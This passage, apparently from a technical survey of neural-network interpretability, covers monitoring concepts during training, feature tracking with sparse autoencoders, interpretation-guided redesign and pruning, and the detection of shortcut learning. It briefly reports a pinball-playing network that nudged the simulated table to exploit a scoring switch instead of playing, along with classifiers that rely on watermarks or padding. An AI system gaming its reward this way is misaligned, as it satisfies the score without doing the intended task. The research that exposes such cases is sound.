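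ConceptEvo then ranked the units in each layer by importance, and the researchers restored a quarter of them at a time to their earlier activations. In the convolutional networks VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, accuracy fell most when they restored the most important quarter. Restoring the least important quarter sometimes raised accuracy. This is better evidence than the map alone because it shows that the networks were using the changes ConceptEvo ranked highly.

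### What the map showed in runs that failed

To see what a failing run looks like on the map, Park and colleagues trained VGG16 and ConvNeXt at five times the recommended learning rate, and InceptionV3 at 33 times. They measured the diversity of concepts by the differential entropy of the units' positions on a two-dimensional version of the map. This entropy is higher when the units are more spread out.

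| Run | Diversity score, with the epoch in brackets |
|---|---|
| VGG16, normal rate | 1.10 (0), 1.90 (5), 2.06 (21), 2.09 (207) |
| VGG16, rate too high | 1.89 (3), 1.48 (12), −1.80 (13), −1.80 (14) |
| ConvNeXt, rate too high | 1.83 (13), 1.64 (14), 1.59 (15), 1.52 (16) |
| InceptionV3, rate too high | 1.82 (4), 1.32 (70), 1.54 (71), 1.80 (100) |

Unlike ordinary entropy, this score can be negative. If a cloud of points shrinks by a factor c without changing shape, the score falls by ln c. The drop from 1.48 to −1.80 in VGG16 therefore corresponds to a cloud about 27 times narrower. After this drop, almost all units in the last convolutional layer responded to image backgrounds, and the lost concepts did not return after another 40 epochs of training.

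InceptionV3's accuracy collapsed at epoch 70 but recovered within a few epochs, and so did its diversity. Park and colleagues think it recovered because many of its concepts had survived. They suggest that developers could use the map to decide whether to continue a failing run, and give VGG16 and ConvNeXt as examples of runs to stop.

The scores in the table don't support a simple rule for when to stop training. InceptionV3 recovered from a score of 1.32, while ConvNeXt, which they would stop, was still at 1.52. The scores may not be comparable because the two networks differ in design, but then a developer would need to know what score is normal for each design. The score also depends on how the program flattens 30 dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

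Park and colleagues also reported that concepts change more slowly in networks that overfit. They caused overfitting in VGG16 by removing dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, and measured how far the units moved on average as training accuracy rose. Between about 25% and 50% accuracy, the units moved 7% less than in a normal VGG16, and between 50% and 75% they moved 39% less. In ConvNeXt, where the researchers turned off a different safeguard, the differences were only about 1% and 5%. An overfitting network also gains training accuracy faster, so its units may have moved less because they had less time.

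### Measuring the distance to named concepts

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, wanted to follow concepts without training a shared space or asking people to describe units. At each checkpoint, their method uses CLIP-Dissect, the labelling program described earlier, to score how well each unit fits each word in a list. If f(wᵢ) is CLIP's list of numbers for word i, a unit's position u is a weighted average of these lists:

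u = Σᵢ λᵢ f(wᵢ), λᵢ = exp(simᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(simⱼ/T)

Here simᵢ is the unit's score for word i, and a lower T gives more weight to the best-fitting words. A unit that fits only "garden" and "stairs", and fits them equally well, would lie about halfway between the two.

The researchers then choose a set of anchors A, which are words for concepts that a good network should represent. The anchor distance is the average distance from each anchor to the nearest unit:

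d = (1/|A|) Σₐ minⱼ ‖uⱼ − f(a)‖

For example, suppose three anchors lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10. If the network's three units are bunched at 0, 1 and 2, the distances from the anchors to the nearest unit are 0, 2 and 8, so d is 3.3. If the units are spread out at 0, 5 and 9, the distances are 0, 1 and 1, and d is 0.67. A lower d therefore means that the units cover the concepts better. But d depends only on the unit nearest each anchor, so hundreds of units could respond to the same background without raising it, as long as a few others covered the anchors.

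Khan and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, to recognise places. After one epoch, the units in its last group of layers were bunched near the word "texture" and none matched an object or a scene, but many did by the end of training. Most of the spreading out happened early, and two of the three units the researchers followed in detail kept their concepts for the last 30 of the 40 epochs.

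Khan and colleagues then repeated the training with a fixed high learning rate. The units stayed bunched together, and the anchor distance was 0.47, compared with 0.38 in the normal run. They concluded that a fall in diversity during training indicates a problem, and later added the anchor distance to the loss as a term.

### Would the ordinary curves have given the same warning?

Concept-Monitor's bad run ended with an accuracy of 3% because of its high learning rate. The accuracy curve would have shown this failure without any analysis of what the network's units responded to. Accuracy would also have revealed the overfitting in the VGG16, which classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 37% of the test images.

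Park and colleagues make a stronger claim about the VGG16 run with the high learning rate, where signs of trouble appeared on the map before accuracy reached zero. But accuracy was also falling sharply, so these signs count as early warning only if they appeared before a developer would have noticed the fall. At epoch 3, the failing run's diversity score was about the same as the normal run's at epoch 5. In InceptionV3, diversity was lowest in the same epoch that accuracy collapsed. The experiments therefore show that concepts disappear when training fails, but not that they disappear early enough to be a useful warning.

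Researchers also caused all of these faults on purpose and knew what to look for. They describe a handful of runs, too few to estimate how often a healthy run would set off a false alarm. ConceptEvo needs about three and a half hours of one-off preparation, then about an hour on one graphics card to place each checkpoint on the map. An epoch of ConvNeXt takes 1.56 hours, so ConceptEvo can keep up with training, but AutoTrainer's simple rules need far less computing time.

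A fair test would need many training runs, including some whose outcome is hard to predict. Researchers would have to fix the rule for raising an alarm before looking at the test runs, then compare it with an equally careful rule based only on loss and accuracy. The comparison would count both false alarms and the epochs of training saved.

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, ran a test of this kind, though not for concepts. They collected 23,788 runs of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on two datasets of small images. Each run lasted at most 15 epochs and had its own combination of learning rate, batch size and two other settings. After a first round, they focused part of the sampling on settings near the boundary between success and failure, so that the outcomes would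 not be obvious. They set aside a fifth of the combinations for the final test.

Their program predicted whether a run would end in the better half for its network and dataset, using only the run's settings and first five epochs. The AUC was between 0.983 and 0.998, and predictions were already useful after one epoch. In a separate comparison without the settings, internal signals improved on predictions from loss and accuracy curves in every case, but the gain ranged from negligible to substantial. These signals included how consistently the gradients pointed in the same direction and how much the weights had grown.

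Measures of concept diversity would have to predict better than these signals, which take much less compute. Naik and colleagues did not include any of these signals. The signals' predictions are already so accurate that concept measures may add little for runs that simply fail to learn, at least in short runs on small images.

Internal signals may be more useful when there are no labels, because a developer then has no accuracy curve to watch. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images, and a common fault is collapse, in which it gives almost the same activations for every image. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a simple clustering model to the network's output and tracks the ratio

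β / βc, where βc = 1/λ

λ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most, and β measures how tight the clustering model expects its clusters to be. A ratio above 1 means that the activations are spread widely enough to separate into clusters. If β is 0.5 and λ is 4, the ratio is 2. If the activations then contract until λ is 1, the ratio falls to 0.5.

When Yang caused a gradual collapse in a self-supervised network, this ratio changed eight epochs before cluster accuracy did. In other runs, Yang disturbed training midway, and the ratio changed within one batch while the training loss stayed within its usual noise. This comes closer to early warning than the ConceptEvo and Concept-Monitor results, because Yang compared the signal's timing with that of ordinary measures. But the faults were again deliberate, and the ratio does not show which concepts the network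 is losing.

Concept monitoring is most useful in runs that look healthy. Network B from the first chapter, which recognises ferries by the water around them, would have had normal loss and accuracy curves throughout. If a monitor showed after a few epochs that most of its units had moved towards "water", a developer could stop the run and collect photographs of ferries in dry dock. Khan and colleagues mention a similar use, placing anchors for unwanted concepts and watching whether units approach them. However, the faults in the failing runs that they and Park's group analysed all showed in the accuracy too.

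### Following single features in transformers

ConceptEvo and Concept-Monitor give each unit one position, which fits poorly if a unit has several unrelated meanings. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by finding directions in activation space, and researchers have begun to apply them to training checkpoints, mostly of language models. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), for instance, trains a sparse autoencoder at every checkpoint and pairs the features of consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between their activations.

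Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used sparse autoencoders to follow features across the epochs and layers of a small vision transformer. They trained the transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, and trained separate autoencoders for different layers and checkpoints. To find a feature in another layer, they looked for the feature there whose activations ranked the test images most similarly. They also applied the original autoencoder to the other layer's activations, and kept the better of the two matches.

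Järve and colleagues looked for migration, a change during training in the layer where a feature is easiest to detect. They counted a feature as migrating if it moved by more than one layer. Most migration happened early in training and went towards the input. At most 4% of the features at any starting point moved towards the output. The features also became more specific. Of the features followed from epoch 1, 70 out of 825 responded mainly to one class, compared with 461 out of 1,406 of those followed from epoch 300.

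The deeper layers stabilised earlier and more firmly than the shallow ones, which seems to be the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues found in convolutional networks. But Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA, which compares a whole layer with its final state, whereas Järve and colleagues asked whether individual features stay in the same layer. Without the same measurement on a convolutional network, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the type of network.

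Järve and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders may miss a feature that is present, and that the experiment needs to be repeated with other random starting weights. Taking the best match among hundreds of features also makes chance similarities more likely, although their method ignores the weaker matches.

Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint leaves the problem of matching features afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for all checkpoints together. If eₜ stands for the activations at checkpoint t, it computes

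z = g(Σₜ Wₜeₜ + b), êₜ = Vₜz + bₜ

where g keeps the list z sparse. Every checkpoint shares the same z but has its own decoder Vₜ, so each feature has a separate direction and length at each checkpoint. If a feature's length is close to zero at the first checkpoint and large at the second, it probably appeared in between. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses these lengths to compare checkpoints of language models.

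Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, applied crosscoders to a vision transformer that learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time. As usual in such training, the network got worse at the earlier classes as it learned new ones. The features for the old classes might have faded, or they might have been intact but the final classifier could no longer use them correctly.

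To measure how clearly a layer represents a feature, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the feature's direction and length at one checkpoint. Suppose that a layer has two features, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlap. The capacity of the first is 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74. If it fades to (0.5, 0), its capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09) = 0.41, because the second feature now interferes with it more. If the two were at right angles, fading would not lower the capacity until the feature disappeared completely.

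In the network's second-to-last layer, each stage's important features grew shorter as later stages began, while their overlap stayed much the same. Masip and colleagues then built a new classifier from the features' current directions. This should have restored the lost accuracy if the old classifier had been the only problem, but it did so only for the first two classes and made little difference for the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of the loss.

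In two earlier layers, the features gained capacity during training, whereas previous studies had found that early layers stay stable and that forgetting happens mainly near the output. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they have not tested how much the findings depend on the particular crosscoder. They suggest training sparse autoencoders alongside the network, which would let developers see features fading in time to protect them.

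## Has looking inside led to better networks?

Monitoring can help a developer decide when to stop a failing run, but improving a network that trains normally requires knowing what to change. Zeiler and Fergus expected pictures of the network's features to help with this. In 2013 they used such pictures to alter the network that had won the ImageNet competition, and lowered its error. Other researchers have since used what they learned from inspecting networks to design a new training goal and to choose which filters to delete. Some of these changes clearly helped, but it is often hard to tell whether the inspection was responsible.

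### The 2013 redesign

Zeiler and Fergus first rebuilt the 2012 network. Their copy had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, within 0.1 points of the original, so it was a fair starting point. They then examined the first-layer filters and projected second-layer activations back to the pixels.

The first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few responded to anything in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, meaning false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. The researchers attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2.

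Another fault appeared during training, when a few first-layer filters came to dominate the others. To prevent this, the researchers limited the root mean square of each filter's n weights:

r = √(Σ wᵢ² / n)

If a filter's r exceeds 0.1, the program multiplies each of the filter's weights by 0.1/r. A filter with an r of 0.4 would have its weights divided by four, so it would detect the same pattern but respond less strongly. Zeiler and Fergus considered this step crucial, especially in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128.

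In the redesigned network, the first-layer filters were more distinct, fewer of them were dead, and the second-layer pictures no longer showed aliasing. The top-5 error fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, or about 800 fewer mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. An average of six networks, one of which had wider middle layers, had a top-5 error of 14.8% on the test images, compared with 15.3% for the 2012 winner, which used extra training images.

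### How a large stride distorts a pattern

Suppose that a photograph shows a fence with a post every 5 pixels. As a filter slides along the fence, its response before ReLU might rise and fall as cos(2πx/5), where x is the position in pixels. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels would give cos(2πx/20) instead. The layer keeps only the values at the positions where the filter stops:

```
position              0    2    4    6    8   10   12   14   16   18   20

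stride 2
repeats every 5     1.0 -0.8  0.3  0.3 -0.8  1.0 -0.8  0.3  0.3 -0.8  1.0
repeats every 20    1.0  0.8  0.3 -0.3 -0.8 -1.0 -0.8 -0.3  0.3  0.8  1.0

stride 4
repeats every 5     1.0       0.3      -0.8      -0.8       0.3       1.0
repeats every 20    1.0       0.3      -0.8      -0.8       0.3       1.0
```

At a stride of 4, the two patterns give identical values, so the fence looks as if it had a post every 20 pixels, and the next layer cannot recover the true spacing from this feature map. At a stride of 2, the values differ, so the feature map preserves the 5-pixel spacing.

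In general, a stride of S preserves only waves longer than 2S pixels. The limit is 8 pixels for a stride of 4 and 4 pixels for a stride of 2. The fence's pattern repeats at an interval between these limits, so only the stride of 2 preserves it. A stride of 2 still causes some aliasing, since a pattern that repeats every 3 pixels would look as if it repeated every 6.

The smaller stride applies each filter at about four times as many positions, so the first layer needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications, even though each filter has fewer weights. Zeiler and Fergus also used a stride of 2 in the second layer, so the larger maps don't increase the computation in later layers.

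### How much of the gain came from the pictures?

Zeiler and Fergus made several changes at once and did not report the effect of each. They changed the filter size and the strides, rescaled the dominant filters, and added connections in layers 3 to 5. Krizhevsky and colleagues had left these connections out because they had split their network between two graphics cards. The added connections were not based on the pictures but may account for part of the 1.6-point improvement.

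The researchers also tried changing the size of layers or removing them, and trained each new version from scratch:

| Network | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2012 network | 18.1% |
| Copy without layers 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| Copy without layers 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| Copy without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |
| Redesigned network | 16.5% |
| Redesigned, with wider middle layers | 16.0% |
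| Redesigned, with wider middle and fully connected layers | 16.9% |

Widening the middle layers, which no visualisation had suggested, lowered the error by another 0.5 points, almost a third of the redesign's improvement. In the same table, removing either pair of layers added about 4 points to the error, while removing both pairs added 32. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from these removals, without looking at any features, that the network's overall depth matters more than any single section.

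Trying designs without looking at the features might therefore have produced one as good as Zeiler and Fergus's, but it would have been slow. Training one network took about 12 days on a single graphics card, so trying ten alternatives in turn would have taken about four months. Pictures of the features are valuable if they reduce the number of designs that have to be tried. Zeiler and Fergus explored different architectures, but without a count of those that failed, it is unclear how many attempts the pictures saved. A fair test would give two designers the same number of training runs and let only one of them see the features.

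There is better evidence that the network had an aliasing problem than that fixing it lowered the error. If aliasing was the problem, a smaller stride should have cleaned up the second-layer pictures, and it did. But the researchers did not change the stride alone, so their results do not show how much the smaller stride helped accuracy.

### What later designers gave as their reasons

*How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation methods, lists network design among their practical uses. But the designers of two influential networks, VGG and ConvNeXt, explain their choices mainly by calculation and measured accuracy.

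Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced the VGG networks, including VGG-16, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. They note that the best entries of 2013, including Zeiler and Fergus's, had used smaller filters and strides in the first layer. They went further and used 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1 in every layer. Zeiler and Fergus's redesign may have influenced Simonyan and Zisserman as a precedent, but the aim of the VGG work was to test greater depth, which small filters made feasible.

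Three 3 × 3 layers in a row cover the same 7 × 7 area of the image as one layer of 7 × 7 filters. If every layer has C feature maps, the weights number

3 × (3² × C²) = 27C² for the three small layers
7² × C² = 49C² for the single large layer

The three layers also apply ReLU three times instead of once, which lets them compute more complicated functions. To test this, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in one network with a single 5 × 5 layer, and the top-1 error was 7% higher. They also dropped the damping between neighbouring feature maps because it did not help their network, although it had lowered the 2012 network's error. They already knew how to look inside a network, having published heat maps a year earlier.

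ResNet's first layer has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, the same as the 2013 redesign, but the match alone doesn't show that its designers followed the earlier diagnosis. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes ResNet's division of computation among its stages as largely empirical.

ConvNeXt's designers started from a ResNet-50 and borrowed features one at a time from Swin, a vision transformer. After each change, they retrained the network and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. A modern training procedure alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and changes to the architecture then brought it to 81.4%. For instance, enlarging the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 added 0.7 points, as did removing most of the nonlinear functions. The designers got these ideas by comparing the two architectures, not by looking at what the filters had learned.

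One of the changes bears directly on the 2013 diagnosis. Liu and colleagues replaced ResNet's first layer, and the pooling after it, with 4 × 4 filters that move four pixels at a time. Accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.5%, so going back to a stride of 4 did not lower it.

This doesn't prove that Zeiler and Fergus were wrong about their own network, which differed in many other ways. But aliasing in one feature map doesn't necessarily mean that the whole layer has lost information, because other filters may separate the patterns that this one doesn't. The ResNet's first layer had 64 filters, enough to preserve all 48 numbers in a 4 × 4 patch of a colour image. A visualisation can therefore show a real distortion that has little effect on accuracy.

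Dominant filters have also reappeared as a problem. According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), ConvNeXt V2 rescales its units' activations relative to one another so that no dead or dominant unit can stall the network. Zeiler and Fergus had dealt with a similar imbalance by limiting the weights.

### Training a network to cover more concepts

Concept-Monitor's developers used their observations to change the training goal instead of the architecture. Because the units had stayed bunched together in their bad run, Khan and colleagues added the anchor distance d, which is lower when the units cover the chosen concepts better, to the ordinary loss:

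L = L_standard + βd

They set β to 1. Gradient descent can reduce d only if d changes smoothly with the weights. The IoU score from Network Dissection doesn't change smoothly, because each pixel is either above the cut-off or not, so they used a smooth version of the CLIP-Dissect score. To save computing time, they calculated d for one late layer, using only the current batch of training images, which made d noisier.

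They tested the extra term on two networks that learned to recognise places:

| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable units | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.48% ± 0.13 | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with the term | 48.33% ± 0.08 | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.12% ± 0.44 | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, with the term | 49.32% ± 0.02 | 361 | 0.27 |

ResNet-18 gained 0.85 points in accuracy, far more than the spread in its results. ResNet-50 gained only 0.20 points, less than half the spread for the standard network, so its gain could be due to chance. ResNet-50 also lost a third of its interpretable units. Khan and colleagues say that their term increases both accuracy and interpretability, but the table supports this only for ResNet-18. The anchor distance depends only on the unit nearest each concept, so it could improve even while interpretable units disappeared.

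Even for ResNet-18, the accuracy may have risen because of CLIP rather than greater diversity. The extra term compares the network's units with CLIP's outputs for the training images, so the network may have picked up some of what CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of images and texts. Khan and colleagues could have checked this by adding a term that also used CLIP but did not reward diversity.

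### Choosing which filters to delete

Pruning removes filters to make a network smaller and faster. The removed filters may include ones that still do something useful, not just dead ones. A common rule is to remove the filters with the smallest weights, on the assumption that they produce the weakest activations. This rule needs no images, but it ignores the network's task.

Suppose a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes now only has to tell cats from dogs. A wheel detector may have large weights, so a rule that removes filters with small weights would keep it, although it contributes almost nothing to the cat or dog score. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) proposed using layer-wise relevance propagation to find such filters. The method runs a few images of the relevant classes through the network, passes relevance back from the correct class, and adds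 up how much each filter receives. It then removes the 5% of filters with the least relevance, recalculates relevance in the smaller network, and repeats.

The benefit depends on whether the network can be retrained afterwards. When Yeom and colleagues retrained VGG-16 after each step, choosing filters by relevance beat choosing them by weight size on all five datasets, but by only 0.06 to 3.1 points. On ResNet-50, the difference reached 6 points on one dataset. Without retraining, and with only ten images for each of three classes, the largest gaps were 27 points for VGG-16, 48 for ResNet-18 and 30 for ResNet-50. Retraining lets the remaining filters make up for a poor choice, so choosing carefully matters most when there is too little data to retrain.

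The team, which included developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, also reported results less favourable to the method. On VGG-16, two gradient-based rules saved more computation than relevance did, because relevance removed more filters from the upper layers, where each filter requires fewer calculations. In small networks that classified points on a plane, the first 250 units chosen by relevance and by weight size overlapped by less than 10%, yet the pruned networks often performed about equally well. A network may have many sets of dispensable units, so successful pruning doesn't prove that the rule identified the only unimportant ones.

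Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, found a weakness in the method. If pruning damages one class, less relevance flows back from that class, so its filters receive lower scores and are likely to go next. The damage then feeds on itself until the network predicts only one class. To prevent this, they check the harmonic mean of the class accuracies after every step:

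A = N / Σ (1/Aᵢ)

where N is the number of classes and Aᵢ is the accuracy for class i. Two classes at 0.9 each give 0.90, whereas accuracies of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.89, and a class that fails completely brings A to zero. If A drops, the program undoes the step and removes half as many filters. When even one filter is too many, it tries up to ten candidates separately and removes the one that does the least harm.

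Yasui and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes without retraining. They scored each method by its average accuracy as the share of deleted filters rose to 95%. On VGG-16, choosing filters by relevance scored 0.749 and choosing them by weight size scored 0.429. Adding the accuracy check raised these scores to 0.864 and 0.812, so weight size with the check did better than relevance without it. The gap between the two rules shrank from 0.32 to 0.05. Measuring the effect of each removal, a form of trial and error, therefore replaced most of what the explanation had contributed.

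Relevance can also do worse than chance. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, compared several ways of pruning without retraining, using a similar score in which higher numbers mean that accuracy lasts longer:

| How the program chooses units | ResNet-18, small images | ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Smallest weights | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Least relevance | 65.6 | 18.2 |
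| Smallest measured effect, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 |
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 |

Choosing what to remove by relevance worked far better than choosing by weight size on ResNet-18, but worse than removing at random on ResNet-50. Bauvin and colleagues suggest that some explanation methods give scores that are too specific to single classes to work well in a large network. Yasui and colleagues had found relevance much better than weight size on ResNet-50, but they used only two classes, which may explain part of the difference. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) also reports that the gain over weight size depends on the architecture, and that weight size works unusually well on VGG-16.

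The pruning method C-SWAP cuts a unit's outgoing connections and measures how the probability of the correct class changes. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the effect is (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.8 = −0.25. C-SWAP averages this effect over many images and uses a statistical test to check whether the cut affects any class. It immediately removes units that have no clear effect or make the predictions worse, and keeps the others until the end. In ResNet-18, it could remove up to half of the weights without loss of accuracy.

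Most of C-SWAP's advantage on ResNet-50 comes from removing units as it goes, so that it tests each remaining unit in the already pruned network. Measuring every unit's effect first and then pruning in that order gave a score of 42.3 instead of 80.3. A unit that seems unnecessary in the full network may become essential once its duplicates are removed, and measuring all the effects beforehand cannot detect this.

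Researchers now apply similar ideas to transformers. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which parts of an image exchange information. They mapped each head's behaviour and grouped heads that responded similarly to 50,000 photographs. Some heads in late layers resembled those in much earlier ones, which suggested that the network contained duplicates.

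Książek and colleagues then pruned the heads and reported that this saved more computation than an earlier method that reuses whole blocks of layers, while accuracy remained high. But they made the final choice of heads with a selector that learned its scores during further training. To find out what the maps added, they would need to compare their results with those of someone who used the same selector without having seen the maps.

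## How have networks been caught relying on the wrong cues?

Pruning and redesign are worthwhile only if a network has learned the right task. Some networks score well on test images by relying on a shortcut, such as the water that network B used to recognise ferries, and then fail on images without it. Researchers have exposed such cases by studying heat maps, testing networks on images from other places, and changing one detail of an image to see whether the answer changes.

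### A horse that seemed to do arithmetic

Researchers often compare networks that rely on the wrong cues to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums and gave the answers by scraping the ground with a hoof. According to the Bernstein Network (2019), a German neuroscience research network, Hans got 90% of the sums right by responding to the reactions of the person asking. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that he could not answer when he couldn't see the person's face. The sums were no harder then, so he must have been getting the answers from the face.

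Training can produce shortcuts because the loss depends on whether an answer is right, not on which cue led to it. Suppose that every photograph of a horse contains a copyright tag, which sets one activation x₁ to 5, and the outline of a horse, which sets another activation x₂ to 1. In all other photographs both are 0. If the score for "horse" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the sigmoid turns it into a probability p, the gradient for a photograph of a horse is

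∂L/∂wᵢ = −(1 − p)xᵢ

If both weights start at zero, the tag's weight grows five times as fast as the outline's. The score multiplies each weight by its activation again, so the tag contributes 25 times as much as the outline. As p approaches 1, both gradients shrink towards zero, so the outline's weight almost stops growing.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, cite a 2024 study which proposed that a network may favour a strong, easily detected cue over one that predicts the label better but is harder to extract. In their own tests, which used planted white squares as the shortcut, convolutional networks relied on the squares less than vision transformers did.

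### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that doesn't use a neural network. Both did very well on the test images, including those of horses.

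The researchers then made heat maps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation. For some photographs of horses, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed in years of using the collection. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag worked on them too.

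Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this explanation by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The heat map revealed the fault and the edits confirmed it, though the faulty classifier in this often-cited case was not a convolutional network. The Bernstein Network adds that the system labelled images with a lot of water as ships and images with rails as trains, much as network B would.

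Heat maps also revealed an unexpected strategy in a neural network that played a computer version of pinball. The network scored better than human players, but late in training its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and saw that the network never used the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few strong nudges, but the simulated one allowed the network's nudging. Researchers could not have told from the score alone that the strategy would fail on a real table.

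### Sorting heat maps by computer

Nobody can carefully examine a heat map for every image in a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group. The program computes a heat map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then measures how similar the maps are to each other and groups them by spectral clustering, a method for finding groups whose members are strongly similar to each other and only weakly similar to members of other groups.

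In its simplest form, spectral clustering puts the similarities in a matrix W, adds up each map's similarities in a diagonal matrix D, and finds the eigenvalues of L = D − W. The number of eigenvalues at or near zero is the number of well-separated groups. Here is an example with four heat maps, where A and B highlight a rider and C and D highlight a corner:

```
similarity                        eigenvalues of L

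       A      B      C      D
A      -     1.00   0.05   0.05
B     1.00    -     0.05   0.05     0   0.2   2.1   2.1
C     0.05   0.05    -     1.00
D     0.05   0.05   1.00    -
```

The jump from 0.2 to 2.1, called an eigengap, comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups. If all the similarities were 0.5, the eigenvalues would be 0, 2, 2 and 2. The jump would come after the first eigenvalue, so the maps would form a single group.

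SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs for the Fisher vector classifier. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events in another. In the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, the maps highlighted the tag.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the edges of the others. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding looked uniform, and one group of heat maps highlighted it. Changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they went through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, which makes it the clearest evidence that clustering is useful.

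Someone still has to look at the groups and decide which are suspicious. The method can also split one shortcut into several groups, as it did with the tag. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that the method compares where the maps are bright, not what the bright regions contain. Images with a watermark that moves from corner to corner would be scattered across groups, each of which might be too small to attract attention.

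Their alternative is to use a second program to outline named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "rock" or "watermark", and average the heat map A over each part:

ā = (1/Z) Σ M(x, y) A(x, y)

where M is 1 inside the part and 0 outside, and Z is the number of pixels in the part. A watermark of 100 pixels with a total relevance of 50 scores 0.5, while a background of 10,000 pixels with a total of 1,000 scores only 0.1. The program ranks the parts in each image and combines the results for parts with the same name, wherever they appear.

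Hinns and Martens tried this on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. They trained one network on images that nearly always showed each activity in the same kind of setting, and another on a more varied mixture. The person mattered most in only one of the six combinations of network and activity, even though the person performs the action. The network trained on the varied mixture gave the person more weight than the other network did in all three activities, but it still depended heavily on the background.

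The tables are easier to read than groups of maps, but someone usually has to decide which parts to outline. In one test, Hinns and Martens put "watermark" on the list themselves. A list of aeroplane parts would probably have omitted the padding at the edge of the image, so SpRAy is better suited to finding cues nobody has thought of.

In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe three free packages for this kind of analysis, which compute heat maps, cluster them and display the clusters in a web browser. They report that researchers have already used the packages to find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet.

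Networks can also learn shortcuts from unlabelled images. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) used explanation methods to find Clever Hans effects in networks trained this way, and that common benchmarks had failed to reveal them. Developers often build many classifiers on one such network, so a single shortcut could affect all of them.

### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

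Medical images contain many possible shortcuts because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviews ways to find and correct such shortcuts, covering 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new patients from all three sources.

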